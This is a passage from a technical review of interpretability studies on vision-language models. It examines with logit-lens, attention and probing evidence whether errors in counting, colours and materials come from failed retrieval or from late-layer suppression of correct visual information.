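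These percentages are less informative than the reversal. The average after the change includes the final layer, where the MDR largely determines whether a case counts as a failure or a success. Failures would therefore tend to show a fall, and successes a rise, even if the earlier layers favoured neither answer. A fall can also occur when the visual answer was never ahead. For example, a change from −0.5 to −2 counts as a shift towards the text.

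### When an early lead is only a default

Li and colleagues look most closely at a photograph of a yellow banana next to brown donuts. The false description says that the banana appears brown, and LLaVA-1.6-7B answers "brown". "Yellow" is more probable than "brown" from the early layers. The MDR peaks around layer 15 of 32, and "yellow" is the most probable word by layers 19–21. After layer 21, "brown" becomes the most probable word and "yellow" drops to about tenth.

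The trace doesn't show whether the model recognised the yellow in the picture and then lost it, or only expected a banana to be yellow. A model with no picture would probably also favour "yellow" over "brown". The same doubt applies to the averages, which are positive even in early layers, before much visual information has normally reached the answer position. GPT-4o generated the false answers as substitutes for the true ones, so the true answers may often have been the more likely guesses.

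The banana example also doesn't fit the explanation that Li and colleagues suggest for the late reversal. They suspect that late layers retain strong language priors because the language model learned from far more text than images. Here the prior and the picture both favoured "yellow", but the late layers followed a sentence in the prompt and the model answered "brown".

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. The picture shows a slanted line inside a circle and, at the right edge, a column of 11 dots. The line would hit the top dot if extended, but 131 people placed it at dot 4.65 on average. Qwen2.5-VL-32B made the same kind of error and averaged 5.22. The encoder doesn't seem to be responsible, because probes on its output located the correct dot with an average error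 of only 0.61 dots on 68 generated variants of the picture.

Watanabe and colleagues started the model's reply with a fixed phrase and used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 through the model's 64 layers. After "The line would hit the", the correct digit "1" became the most probable in layers 35–45, with a peak probability of about 0.4 to 0.5. By the final layer, its probability had fallen to 0.04, while "5" had 0.29. This looks like late-layer suppression of a correct spatial judgment.

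However, "1" also led in the middle layers after "The topmost dot is the", and finished at 0.94. That sentence can be completed without looking at the line, so the model may start with "1" by default whenever it numbers dots from the top. "1" doesn't lead after every phrase, since "5" led after "The number five is the". But that phrase contains its own answer, so it doesn't test whether "1" is a default for numbering dots. The study ran ten trials per phrase, all on one picture in which "1" was always correct. Watanabe and colleagues recommend a follow-up in which the correct dot is in the middle of the column. If the line pointed to dot 7 and "7" led in the middle layers, a default would be a much less likely explanation.

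Another way to detect a default is to run the prompt without the picture. Zhou, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations*, compare the runs with and without the picture at every layer. In one of their traces, the correct word "motorcycle" peaks at layer 23 of 32 and drops at layer 24, where the false word "truck" peaks. "Truck" also rises in the run without the picture, which is good evidence that it came from the prior. They warn that the most probable word in a middle layer can also come from the prior, in which case a method that restores it would restore a guess.

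A word can fall in the late layers without any loss of visual information. In another trace from Zhou, Zhang and Chen, "motorcycle" falls at layer 31 of 32 while "and" rises, both with and without the picture. They treat this as suppression by the prior too. But "and" doesn't describe anything in the picture, and the last layers may just be selecting between a noun and a conjunction. This ambiguity especially affects captions and matters less for questions that call for a single colour or number.

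A third check is to compare an altered picture with the ordinary version. Zhou, Zhang and Wang do this with probes. They subtract the ordinary picture's result from the altered one's, which cancels any preference common to both. The same subtraction would work with the logit lens. Suppose that in some layer the logit of "five" minus the logit of "four" is −3 for an ordinary dog and −1 for a five-legged one. "Five" isn't ahead in either case, but the fifth leg has raised it by 2 relative to "four". A correct answer can also lead without any support from the picture.

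### Colours that overtake the prior

Pictures of blue bananas avoid the problem with the yellow banana, because the model's default colour would be the wrong answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues traced ten models on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours. For each picture, they looked for the crossover, the first layer at which the logit of the colour in the picture stably exceeds that of the usual colour.

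On average, the usual colour leads at first and the colour in the picture overtakes it later, which is the reverse of late-layer suppression. The table shows the average crossover for seven of the ten models and how often the colour in the picture was still ahead after the last layer.

| Model | Layers | Average crossover layer | Share of depth | Picture's colour ahead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
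| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 30 | 10.8 | 36% | 91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 13.5 | 42% | 91% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 28 | 16.8 | 60% | 96% |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | 21.2 | 66% | 58% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 19.8 | 71% | 75% |
| InternVL2-26B | 48 | 17.7 | 37% | 87% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 80 | 45.6 | 57% | 96% |

The size of the lead matters more for a correct answer than how early the crossover happens. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B cross at similar depths, but the picture's colour wins 96% of the time in LLaVA-OneVision and 58% in InternVL2-8B. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-NeXT, the final lead averages only about 0.6 to 1.0 logits, so a small change can reverse it. The larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL cross earlier and finish with wider leads.

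The averages don't show what happens when a model answers "yellow". "Blue" may never have overtaken "yellow", or it may have overtaken it and then fallen behind again. Only the second case would be late-layer suppression. Knowing how many failures are of each kind would be especially useful for InternVL2-8B, where the usual colour wins 42% of the time.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that the failures don't come from weak visual information. They measured how far apart a model's internal vectors were for the altered picture and the ordinary one, at a point before the crossover. The distance was similar whether the model later favoured the picture's colour or the usual one, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20 across the ten models. Across the seven smaller models, this distance correlated only weakly with the success rate (0.198), while the final gap between the two logits correlated strongly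 with it (0.847).

The strong correlation is almost guaranteed, because a success is defined as a case where the final gap favours the picture. The weak correlation is more informative, though the distance reflects any difference between the two runs, not just the colour. Probes trained on the altered attribute itself partly address this problem, since they were about equally confident in successes and failures. So the study gives good evidence that these models register an unusual colour even when they don't report it, but much less evidence that they preferred that colour at an earlier layer and then switched to another answer.

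Rewording the question rarely changes the colour results. In three models, eight wordings produced the same winning answer as the original question 93.9% of the time on average. The study also traced 727 questions about which of two objects is bigger, but those results are less reliable. When the question asked which object was smaller, agreement was close to chance, so the models may have been responding to the word "bigger" instead of comparing the objects.

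### Salience and counting

If late-layer suppression mainly affects salient features, the correct answer to a colour question should lead at first and fall behind in later layers, while the correct answer to a counting question should never lead. Conflict-VQA could test this because it includes both kinds of question, with false counts that are usually off by one or two. But the average traces and the 85% and 89% figures pool these with questions about object presence, other attributes, positions and activities, so an average reversal could come mostly from the colour questions or be just as strong for counts.

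*When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) found that models fail in different ways on colour and material. If salience determined the mechanism, the two should fail in the same way, because both are usually visible across much of an object's surface. Zhang, Zhan and Wang asked three models yes/no questions about attributes of objects in photographs, such as whether a jacket is leather. They concentrated on 10,791 cases in which the correct answer was "no", and measured the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". They estimated each model's prior from a second run with a plain grey image.

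For colours, the models tended to favour the correct "no", but often too weakly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly answered "yes" to 33.8% of these colour questions. The prior seems to have contributed, since colours that the model favoured with the grey image also had more errors, with a correlation of 0.42 across 49 colour words. For materials the correlation was 0.03. The prior predicted individual errors poorly for both colours and materials. Predictions from the grey-image run alone were right about 59% of the time, compared with 57.9% for always predicting the more common outcome.

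Zhang, Zhan and Wang locate the material errors in the late layers. For each material word, they divided the average yes/no difference at a layer by its spread across pictures:

$$\text{SNR}(w,\ell) = \frac{|\mu_{w,\ell}|}{\sigma_{w,\ell}}$$

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 35 near layer 17 to below 0.9 by the final layer, 36, for words with frequent genuine errors, such as "rubber", "paper" and "leather". For material words with few errors, it stayed around 2 to 4. The two groups diverged in layers 28–36, and the paper interprets the fall as a late loss of visual evidence.

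That interpretation is doubtful. A ratio of 35 means that the yes/no difference was almost the same for every picture, which is what a default answer would produce. If the model distinguished rubber from other materials, the difference would vary more between pictures. The ratio also ignores the sign, so it would be just as high if the model always leaned towards the wrong answer. The words the model handled well had much lower ratios in the final layer than the failing words had at layer 17, so a high ratio can't be a reliable sign of good visual information.

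There is better evidence that some information about materials survives until late in the model. A probe trained on the correct answers at layer 28 of 36 reduced wrong "yes" answers by 10.8 percentage points, but increased the rate at which it missed materials that were present by 5.6 points. The model's output layer evidently doesn't make full use of the information the probe found. This is closer to readout failure than to late-layer suppression, because "no" may never have been the model's preferred answer at any layer. Whatever the cause, colour and material don't follow the same pattern, although both are salient.

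Localised details can also be lost in late layers. The illusion picture depends on the angle of one short line and the position of one dot, so it would be a clear example if the early lead of "1" turned out not to be a default. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from letter counting in text-only models. It used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", split equally among the correct answers 1, 2 and 3. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

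The correct count was available earlier, since probes at the last token of the word recovered it with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. Datta and colleagues then took about 100 wrong answers from each of two models and tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew mainly in the last two layers. The feedforward block of the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the attention heads of the last layer about 9, and its feedforward block about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the increase, about 7.5 points, came from the last feedforward block. Larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did instruction-tuned versions.

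So the last layers can push a model away from a correct count and towards a default, much as they might push it from "blue" to "yellow". But the gap doesn't show that the correct count was ever ahead, because it could grow from zero if both answers were improbable until the last layers raised the probability of "1". Some of the loss also happens earlier. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy dropped below 80% at the answer position, which suggests that some of the count information never reached it. Letter counting therefore shows signs of both retrieval failure and a harmful push in the last layers. Counting in pictures may lose more during the transfer, because a word's letters are easier to gather than a dog's legs, which are spread over many image tokens.

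These results don't support a rule that salient features are lost in late layers and counts in middle layers. In the clearest study of unusual colours, the correct colour tends to gain on its rival over successive layers. A text-only model can move away from a correct count in its last two layers. The strength of the model's default answer may matter more than the kind of property. A model can answer "yellow" for a banana or "1" for a letter count without using the evidence, and a late preference for either answer could outweigh a weak signal for the correct one.

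### What the logit lens can miss

The logit lens could also make counting errors look like retrieval failures, because numbers take longer than colours to become readable as words. *Counting Circuits* (2026) finds that when a model counts dots on a plain background, the correct number enters the ten most probable words only in layers 19–26 and ranks first by layers 27 and 28. If this is normal, then when the model miscounts, the correct number will rarely have ranked first in an earlier layer, even if the model had the information.

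Early layers also differ in format from the output layer, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that their results can be noisy. An early positive MDR is therefore weak evidence of a visual preference, especially when both probabilities are tiny. Late results can be misleading too. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens applied to image tokens in layers 26–28 mostly returned commas and small words such as "a" and "in". Removing a component that the tokens' vectors shared with text made the same tokens return words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The vectors already contained information about the objects, but the stronger shared component, which carried no information about the picture, had masked it.

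A lead at the answer position also doesn't prove that the vector there controls the answer. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced only that vector, near the crossover, with the vector from an ordinary picture, at most 1% of answers switched to the usual colour. Later layers can still draw on the image tokens, so the model can rebuild a preference for "blue" after losing it at one position. The correct answer could also lose its lead in the late layers because the model keeps taking in misleading information from elsewhere in the prompt, such as the sentence that calls the banana brown. The logit lens shows when the order of the answers changes, but finding the source requires tracing which positions the model draws on.

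## Where the model looks when it gets details wrong

Attention weights give a first indication of which positions the model uses. If the model fails to retrieve a detail, the answer position should attend less to the relevant part of the image when the answer is wrong than when it is right. If the model retrieves the detail but late layers override it, attention in the middle layers should be similar either way. Studies that measure attention without changing it have found some support for each pattern.

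### Less attention to miscounted parts

Alzahrani and colleagues marked the altered part in each CounterCount picture, such as the extra wheels on a car. They drew a box around the part by hand, kept only the pixels inside it that belonged to the object, and identified the image tokens covering those pixels. For each layer $\ell$, they computed how much attention one of these tokens receives on average from the answer position:

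$$\bar{A}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H\,|T|}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in T} A_j^{\ell,h}$$

Here $H$ is the number of attention heads, $T$ is the set of tokens covering the altered part, and $A_j^{\ell,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$. Dividing by the size of $T$ prevents a large part from scoring higher just because more tokens cover it.

Averaged over all layers, attention per token was 35.2% higher for correct answers about altered images than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. The pattern was similar when the models completed a sentence instead of choosing an option. These are relative differences, so a 35.2% increase could mean that a token receives 0.27% of the attention instead of 0.20%.

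This is what retrieval failure predicts, but the correct and wrong answers come from different pictures, and some edits were easier than others. For example, a giraffe's five heads may both attract attention and be easy to count, so the attention may not be why the model answered correctly. A stronger comparison would use the same picture with two wordings of the question, one that gets a correct answer and one that doesn't.

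The retrieval-failure explanation is about the middle layers, but an average over all layers doesn't show where the difference arises. Averaging over heads can also hide a large change in the few heads that do the retrieving. The measure covers only the direct route from the picture to the answer position, so it misses visual information that gets there through the question's words.

### The right region and the wrong answer

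The findings of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Seeing but Not Believing* seem to contradict CounterCount. They used questions for which a box marks the part of the picture that contains the answer, and compared attention inside and outside the box. In the deeper layers of six models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families, image tokens inside the box received more attention than those outside it, even when the model answered incorrectly.

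The paper plots the result for wrong answers as curves across the layers, but its numbers for how well attention locates the marked region cover right and wrong answers together. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen token inside the box receives more attention than a randomly chosen token outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the highest-scoring layers on 100 questions about text in photographs.

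| Model | Layers | Best layers for locating the region | Average AUROC of those layers | Average AUROC of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 14, 15, 17, 19 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13–16 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18, 22, 24 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 49–53, 55, 56 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 35, 37, 40, 41, 47, 53, 58 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

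The best layers' scores are slightly inflated because the layers were chosen using the same 100 questions on which they were scored. The layers that the paper's conclusion calls "deep" are not always late. In the two LLaVA models, they lie in or near the middle third, where retrieval normally happens. In the Qwen models, they are mostly in the last third, so these models may still be using the image shortly before they answer.

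The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Alzahrani and colleagues compare attention to the relevant region in correct and wrong answers, while Liu and colleagues compare attention to that region with attention to the rest of the picture. Both findings would hold if, for example, an average image token received 0.10% of the attention, and a token in the relevant region received 0.20% when the answer was wrong and 0.27% when it was right. The model would then attend to the right place even when it answers wrongly, but less strongly than when it answers correctly.

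### One region or several

Unlike counting questions, the questions that Liu and colleagues used usually require a model to find one place in the image and copy what is written there. *Visual CoT* (Shao, Zong and colleagues, 2024) attached a box to each of 438,000 questions, and Liu and colleagues took four sets from that collection, covering text in photographs, scanned documents, receipts and infographics. In these sets, text-recognition software found the words that match the answer, and the box surrounds those words.

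Shao and colleagues' annotation gives each question only one box, so the attention results can't show whether a model found every region it needed. Some of the questions may need more than one. *Watch Wider and Think Deeper* (2026) draws on three of the same four sources and separates questions that need a single box from those that need several.

Missing one region is enough to cause a counting error. Suppose each leg of the five-legged dog covers three image tokens, for a total of 15 relevant tokens. The model attends more to the 12 tokens covering four of the legs than to the rest of the image, and least to the three covering the fifth leg. The AUROC is then 12/15, or 0.80, about the same as the best layers of Gemma-3-4B achieved. By this measure the model has located the legs well, even though it missed the leg that makes the count five instead of four.

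The results are still a problem for the proposed division between salient features and localised details. A price on a receipt is a localised detail, so a wrong answer about it should come from retrieval failure. Yet attention tends to reach the price even when the answer is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the model attends to the right part of a picture of a Logitech product, but its answer includes the phrase "nano receiver". Liu and colleagues suggest that the two terms often occurred together in training. If so, this error looks more like a prior outweighing the picture than a retrieval failure. If retrieval failure is limited to certain questions, they may be those that require the model to combine several regions, whatever the size of each.

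The wrong answers differ in kind, though. The other examples include a partly correct answer and a refusal, and the prompt had told the models to decline if the picture contained no relevant evidence. A model that reads the price correctly but refuses to answer has a different problem from one that misreads it.

### Attention that spreads out during counting

*Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs* (Le, Irawan and Vo, 2026) examined models' attention while they counted several separate objects. Its test, CountingTricks, contains computer-drawn pictures of 3 to 12 squares, triangles or circles in 32 types of layout. Ten open models with 3 to 11 billion parameters had average accuracies from 11.8% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) to 50.5% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B).

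The encoder's attention maps show sharp spots on the individual shapes. In the language model, maps averaged over layers 15–25 are blurred and spread into the background, and they no longer separate the shapes. Those layers fall mostly in the middle third of a 36-layer model such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but mostly in the last third of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Le and colleagues conclude that spatial detail is present at first and then fades.

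This conclusion comes from comparing heatmaps by eye, and averaging over layers can itself produce blur. If one layer attends sharply to the circles on the left and another to those on the right, the average is spread over all of them. Averaging doesn't explain the attention to the background, so that attention is stronger evidence than the blur that the model isn't picking out the shapes.

The models that Le and colleagues analysed gave only about 10.7% of their attention to image tokens and the rest to text. This small share is weak evidence that the models neglected the image, because a small weight on the right token can be enough to copy a detail. Attention also matched the shapes poorly in many cases where the models answered correctly. Le and colleagues interpret this as guessing from priors, but it could equally mean that attention maps don't show how the models count.

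They also tested how much information about the shapes' positions remains at each stage. They trained small object detectors to draw boxes around the shapes using vectors from the encoder, the projector or the language model. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. The detection score fell from 0.554 at the projector to 0.282 in the language model for Qwen2.5-VL, and from 0.705 to 0.372 for Qwen3-VL.

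A detector's score can fall even if the information is still there. The detectors did better on the projector's output than on the encoder's, although the projector can't add any information about the shapes. The score must therefore depend partly on how easily a small detector can use the format of the vectors. The fall inside the language model could also be partly due to a change of format.

Larger circles raised average accuracy from 39% to 53%, and accuracy was lowest when shapes were almost touching, with averages between 11% and 28%. Both results suggest that the encoder fails to separate some of the shapes. But shapes that straddled the corner of four patches, which Le and colleagues expected to be hardest, gave slightly higher accuracy (45%) than shapes centred in one patch (39%), so splitting a shape across patches doesn't seem to make models miscount.

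Blurred attention also can't explain all of the errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B never answered correctly when there were 11 shapes, but was right 20.1% of the time when there were 12. If blurred attention were the only cause, accuracy should fall steadily as shapes are added. The failure at 11 suggests that the model is biased against outputting "11", which is a fault in producing the answer rather than in collecting the evidence.

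### Whether attention predicts correct answers

If attention shows whether a model is using the picture well, it should help predict which answers are correct. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. It measured how evenly attention was spread over the picture and how many separate patches it formed.

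Neither the spread of attention nor the number of separate patches had any useful relationship with correctness. Over 3,090 questions, the correlations were −0.012 and 0.001, and both confidence intervals included zero. Attention did no better on yes/no questions about whether an object was present, where it separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.501 to 0.505 (0.5 is chance). Checking these questions separately matters because pooling different tasks could hide a relationship. For example, five patches of attention are a good sign when there are five objects to count, but perhaps a bad sign when there is one object to find.

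Attention does contain some information about whether an answer is correct. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 reached 0.725. A probe on that model's internal vectors at a single layer reached 0.956, so right and wrong answers are much easier to tell apart using the vectors than using the attention weights. This advantage doesn't hold for every model, since the best such probe on PaliGemma reached only 0.738.

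Hiding the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that models need attention to extract visual features, but that the shape of the attention doesn't indicate whether they will interpret those features correctly. Hiding the same number of random patches would show how much of the loss is specific to high-attention patches.

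These results don't refute CounterCount, because they concern how concentrated attention is, not whether it falls on the right object. Attention focused entirely on the wrong object would count as sharp. In a companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) go further and write that a model can hallucinate while attending to the right region. That agrees with Liu and colleagues, but their paper reports the same two correlations, so it adds no independent evidence.

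An example in *Where Reliability Lives* shows that sharp attention can accompany an error. PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. The dog was wearing one, but the model answered "no" with its attention tightly concentrated in a single patch. The score for "yes" rose through layers 0–10 of 18, but "no" overtook it around layer 14. This resembles late-layer suppression of a small, localised detail, although "yes" might also have been an early default for questions of this form.

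### What attention weights leave out

An attention weight says how much a position takes from a token, but not what it takes. Each head first transforms the token's vector and passes on only some of its content:

$$o^h = \sum_j A_j^h \, W_V^h \, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, and $W_V^h$ is a learned matrix that determines which properties head $h$ copies. Two heads can attend to the same tokens with the same weights, and so have identical attention maps, even if one copies the colour of fur and the other copies the presence of a leg. Only the second head helps the model count legs.

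Counting is also difficult because attention computes a weighted average. If a head attends only to legs, divides its attention equally among them and copies the same "leg" vector from each, its output is the same for four legs (four quarters of the vector) as for five (five fifths). The attention map would correctly cover every leg, but the head's output would contain no information about how many there are.

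Attention can preserve the number of legs if it is split between the legs and other tokens. If each leg has a raw weight of 1 and everything else together has 4, four legs receive 4/8 of the attention, or 50%, and five receive 5/9, or 56%. The "leg" signal is therefore slightly stronger for five. For 17 and 18 objects, the shares would be 81.0% and 81.8%, which are much harder to tell apart. Models may also count in other ways, such as by using the legs' different positions, but in each case the count depends on details that an attention map doesn't show.

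Attention weights also don't show what happens after the copying. Mann and colleagues found that feedforward blocks contributed 82% of the growth in the correct answer's lead at layer 24 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5. The figure was 68% for Qwen2-VL and 48% for PaliGemma. Even if attention delivers the right information to these blocks, the answer can still go wrong there.

Low attention is equally hard to interpret, because it may be a result of the error rather than its cause. If early layers have recognised a dog and made "four" the likely answer, later layers may attend less to the legs, because their attention weights depend on that earlier result. Correct answers would then come with more attention to the legs even if the extra attention did not help produce them.

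Mann and colleagues describe a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5, where attention to the picture narrows sharply at layer 2 of 32, barely changes for about 28 layers and spreads out again at the end. They argue that the model's answer is already fixed before attention spreads out again. PaliGemma doesn't follow this pattern, and the timing alone can't show what caused the answer.

A third possibility is that the encoder causes both the low attention and the error. The attention weight on an image token depends on how well its vector matches the query at the answer position. If the encoder represents a thin fifth leg poorly, the leg's tokens will match a query for "leg" poorly and receive little attention, even if the language model works well.

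Comparing layers could narrow this down. If attention to the fifth leg is already lower in wrong answers before the logit lens shows any preference for "four", that preference can't have caused the low attention, though a poor encoding still could have. If the difference appears only afterwards, the preference is more likely to be the cause. Alzahrani and colleagues also increased the attention directly, which is a better test of whether it affects the answer.

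## Whether the correct information can be decoded from inside the model

Attention weights show which tokens a model attends to, but not what information those tokens contain, which probes test more directly. If a probe can decode a count of objects from the image tokens, the count exists inside the model. Only a probe at the answer position can show that the count reached that position, and if middle-layer retrieval failed, that probe should not be able to decode it.

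### Go stones in the image tokens

Pang and colleagues decoded information from the image tokens. They first trained a toy model with a two-layer encoder and a two-layer language model. It learned to count characters in text up to 99, but black stones on a Go board only up to 49. The boards also held a varying number of white stones, so the model couldn't estimate the count from how full the board was.

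The toy model counted up to 49 stones perfectly but never gave the right number for 50 or more, although it could produce those numbers when counting text. Its wrong answers clustered at 49 and at small numbers such as 5 and 6. A probe on the encoder's output, trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, recovered the exact count on boards with up to 120, so the encoder's output still contained the correct count when the model answered wrongly.

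In a second test, the toy model judged whether a board had as many stones as a text had characters. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model gives this judgment at the answer position, so some information about quantity must have reached that position. That information could have been a rough estimate, which is enough to tell that two very different numbers are unequal.

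The same paper tested Qwen3-VL-32B on 6×6 boards with up to 20 stones, each covering exactly one image token. The model reasoned in writing before it answered. The accuracy of its answers dropped sharply beyond five stones and was close to zero by 15. Probe accuracy was 99.4% at the encoder's output, stayed above 99% through the first 40 of the language model's 64 layers, and declined slightly in the last 20 or so. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the quantity correctly and fails only when it maps the quantity to a number word.

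The probe results for Qwen3-VL don't show that the model combines the stones at the answer position, because the probe only recognises single stones and the researchers add up the results. A high score at layer 40 means that a token showing a stone still carries that information, which is unsurprising when each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it. If the 99% refers to single tokens, it also overstates how well the probe reads whole boards, since $0.99^{36} \approx 0.70$.

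Qwen3-VL's errors in counting stones fit an imprecise count better than an exact count that the output layer turned into the wrong word. Its answers were spread widely above and below the true number, whereas its counts of characters in text were often off by exactly one. If an exact count had reached the answer position and only the final conversion had failed, the errors would probably be more regular, such as "12" for every board with 13 stones.

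Pang and colleagues also argue that models represent quantity separately for pictures and text. In the toy model, counting stones and counting characters required entirely different attention heads in 73.6% of cases. But its language model has only four heads, so if each task relied on one head chosen at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for separate systems.

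### Probes at the answer position

El-Shangiti and colleagues trained probes on the answer position in every layer of the language model, so the probes can show whether the count reached that position. They mainly used four sets of 1,170 pictures, each showing one to nine circles, squares or triangles on a white background, and kept a fifth of each set for testing. Of the four models, the weakest, InternVL2-1B, answered 24–30% of the questions correctly, depending on the set, and the strongest, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 67–92% correctly.

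The simplest probe, which places the count on a straight line, did poorly, especially in later layers. The other three were a classifier with a separate direction for each number, a small neural network, and a probe that arranges the numbers around a circle. When trained on the true count, all three scored above 80% on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Their scores for Qwen3-VL-8B were nearly perfect.

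InternVL2-1B provides the stronger evidence because it was right at most 30% of the time. In an accurate model, a probe can find the true count simply by reading the answer the model is about to give. If an F1 of 80% roughly means that the probe was right on about 80% of the pictures, then the probe was right and the model wrong on at least 50% of them, or about 70% of the model's errors. In that case, information about the correct count had reached the answer position in most of its errors.

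Probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than probes for the model's own answer, which did best near the final layer. The model therefore seems to represent the count before it computes its answer. Either late-layer suppression or readout failure would produce this order.

### How a count can arrive and still not be spoken

El-Shangiti and colleagues favour a form of readout failure in which the true count and the model's answer lie along different directions. A two-dimensional example shows how this could work. Suppose the running vector at the answer position has only two coordinates, and the output layer uses the first as the logit of "five" minus the logit of "four". For an ordinary dog the vector is $(-2, 0)$. A fifth leg moves it 6 units in a direction 80° away from the first axis:

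$$h = (-2, 0) + 6\,(\cos 80^\circ, \sin 80^\circ) \approx (-0.96,\ 5.91)$$

A probe that reads the second coordinate easily separates the two dogs, because the value is 0 for the ordinary dog and 5.91 for the five-legged one. The output layer computes −2 for the ordinary dog and −0.96 for the five-legged one, which makes "four" 7.4 times as probable as "five" for the first and still 2.6 times as probable for the second. The five-legged dog's vector would have to move another 5.5 units in the same direction before "five" became more probable than "four". If the angle were exactly 90°, no distance would be enough. Retraining the output layer to use the second coordinate would fix the error.

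The true-count and own-answer probes had directions with close to zero overlap when they were neural-network or circular probes, and more but still limited overlap when they were simpler probes. The overlap was often low even when the two probes read neighbouring layers.

Low overlap alone doesn't show that the model misaligns the two counts. A running vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so two probes can learn different directions that work equally well. On two of the picture sets, Qwen3-VL-8B was right more than 90% of the time, so its true-count and own-answer probes had almost the same labels. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two true-count probes trained on different halves of the pictures.

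The steering experiment tests whether the direction affects the answer. For each picture, El-Shangiti and colleagues took the probe's direction for the true count, $w_{\text{true}}$, subtracted its direction for the model's original answer, $w_{\text{answer}}$, and added the result to the vector $x$ at the answer position:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \cdot \text{RMS}(x) \cdot \frac{w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{answer}}}{\lVert w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{answer}} \rVert}$$

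Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and $\text{RMS}(x)$, the typical size of the vector's coordinates, scales it to the vector. Steering was tested only on InternVL2-1B, in the layer where the probe worked best. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on pictures with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two other sets. Pushing in random directions left accuracy about the same at low strength and reduced it at high strength. Pushing too hard along the probe's direction also reduced accuracy.

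The later layers must therefore respond to this direction to some extent, so it can't be completely separate from the directions that determine the answer. But the researchers needed the true count to choose the direction for each picture, so they supplied the correct answer themselves. Even with this help, the model was wrong more than half the time. Steering towards a wrong number would be a better control than a random direction. If the model gave that number just as readily, the experiment would show that steering can push its answers towards any count, not that it had been using the true one.

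A third kind of probe predicted whether the model's answer was wrong. When it predicted an error, El-Shangiti and colleagues told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again. Accuracy improved by 5.3 points on average and by up to 15.6. This suggests that the models could sometimes produce the correct count, although ruling out one wrong answer also makes a second guess more likely to be right.

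### Barrels, pedestrians and indicator lights

The gap between probes and answers also appears in more realistic pictures. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make scenes that differ in a single respect, such as the number of traffic barrels ahead. They trained probes on 400 pictures for each possible answer and tested most of the probes in a simulated town that was not in the training pictures. The table compares the models' answers with those of probes that read only the answer position after the last layer, for objects 5 metres from the camera.

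| Question | InternVL3.5-2B: answer | InternVL3.5-2B: probe | Qwen3-VL-2B: answer | Qwen3-VL-2B: probe | Ovis2.5-2B: answer | Ovis2.5-2B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of barrels, 0–4 | 74.2% | 96.1% | 88.0% | 97.6% | 86.8% | 98.4% |
| Number of pedestrians, 0–4 | 75.8% | 84.6% | 78.3% | 88.2% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| Which of a truck's indicators is on | 50.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
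| Which way a pedestrian is walking | 53.0% | 63.0% | 45.0% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Which way a bicycle is moving | 50.0% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% | 49.0% | 84.0% |

The indicator light is the clearest evidence that localised details can reach the answer position. It is a small lamp on one side of a truck, yet in InternVL3.5 the probe found it almost every time, while the model answered at chance level. The barrel counts also reached the answer position more reliably than the models reported them.

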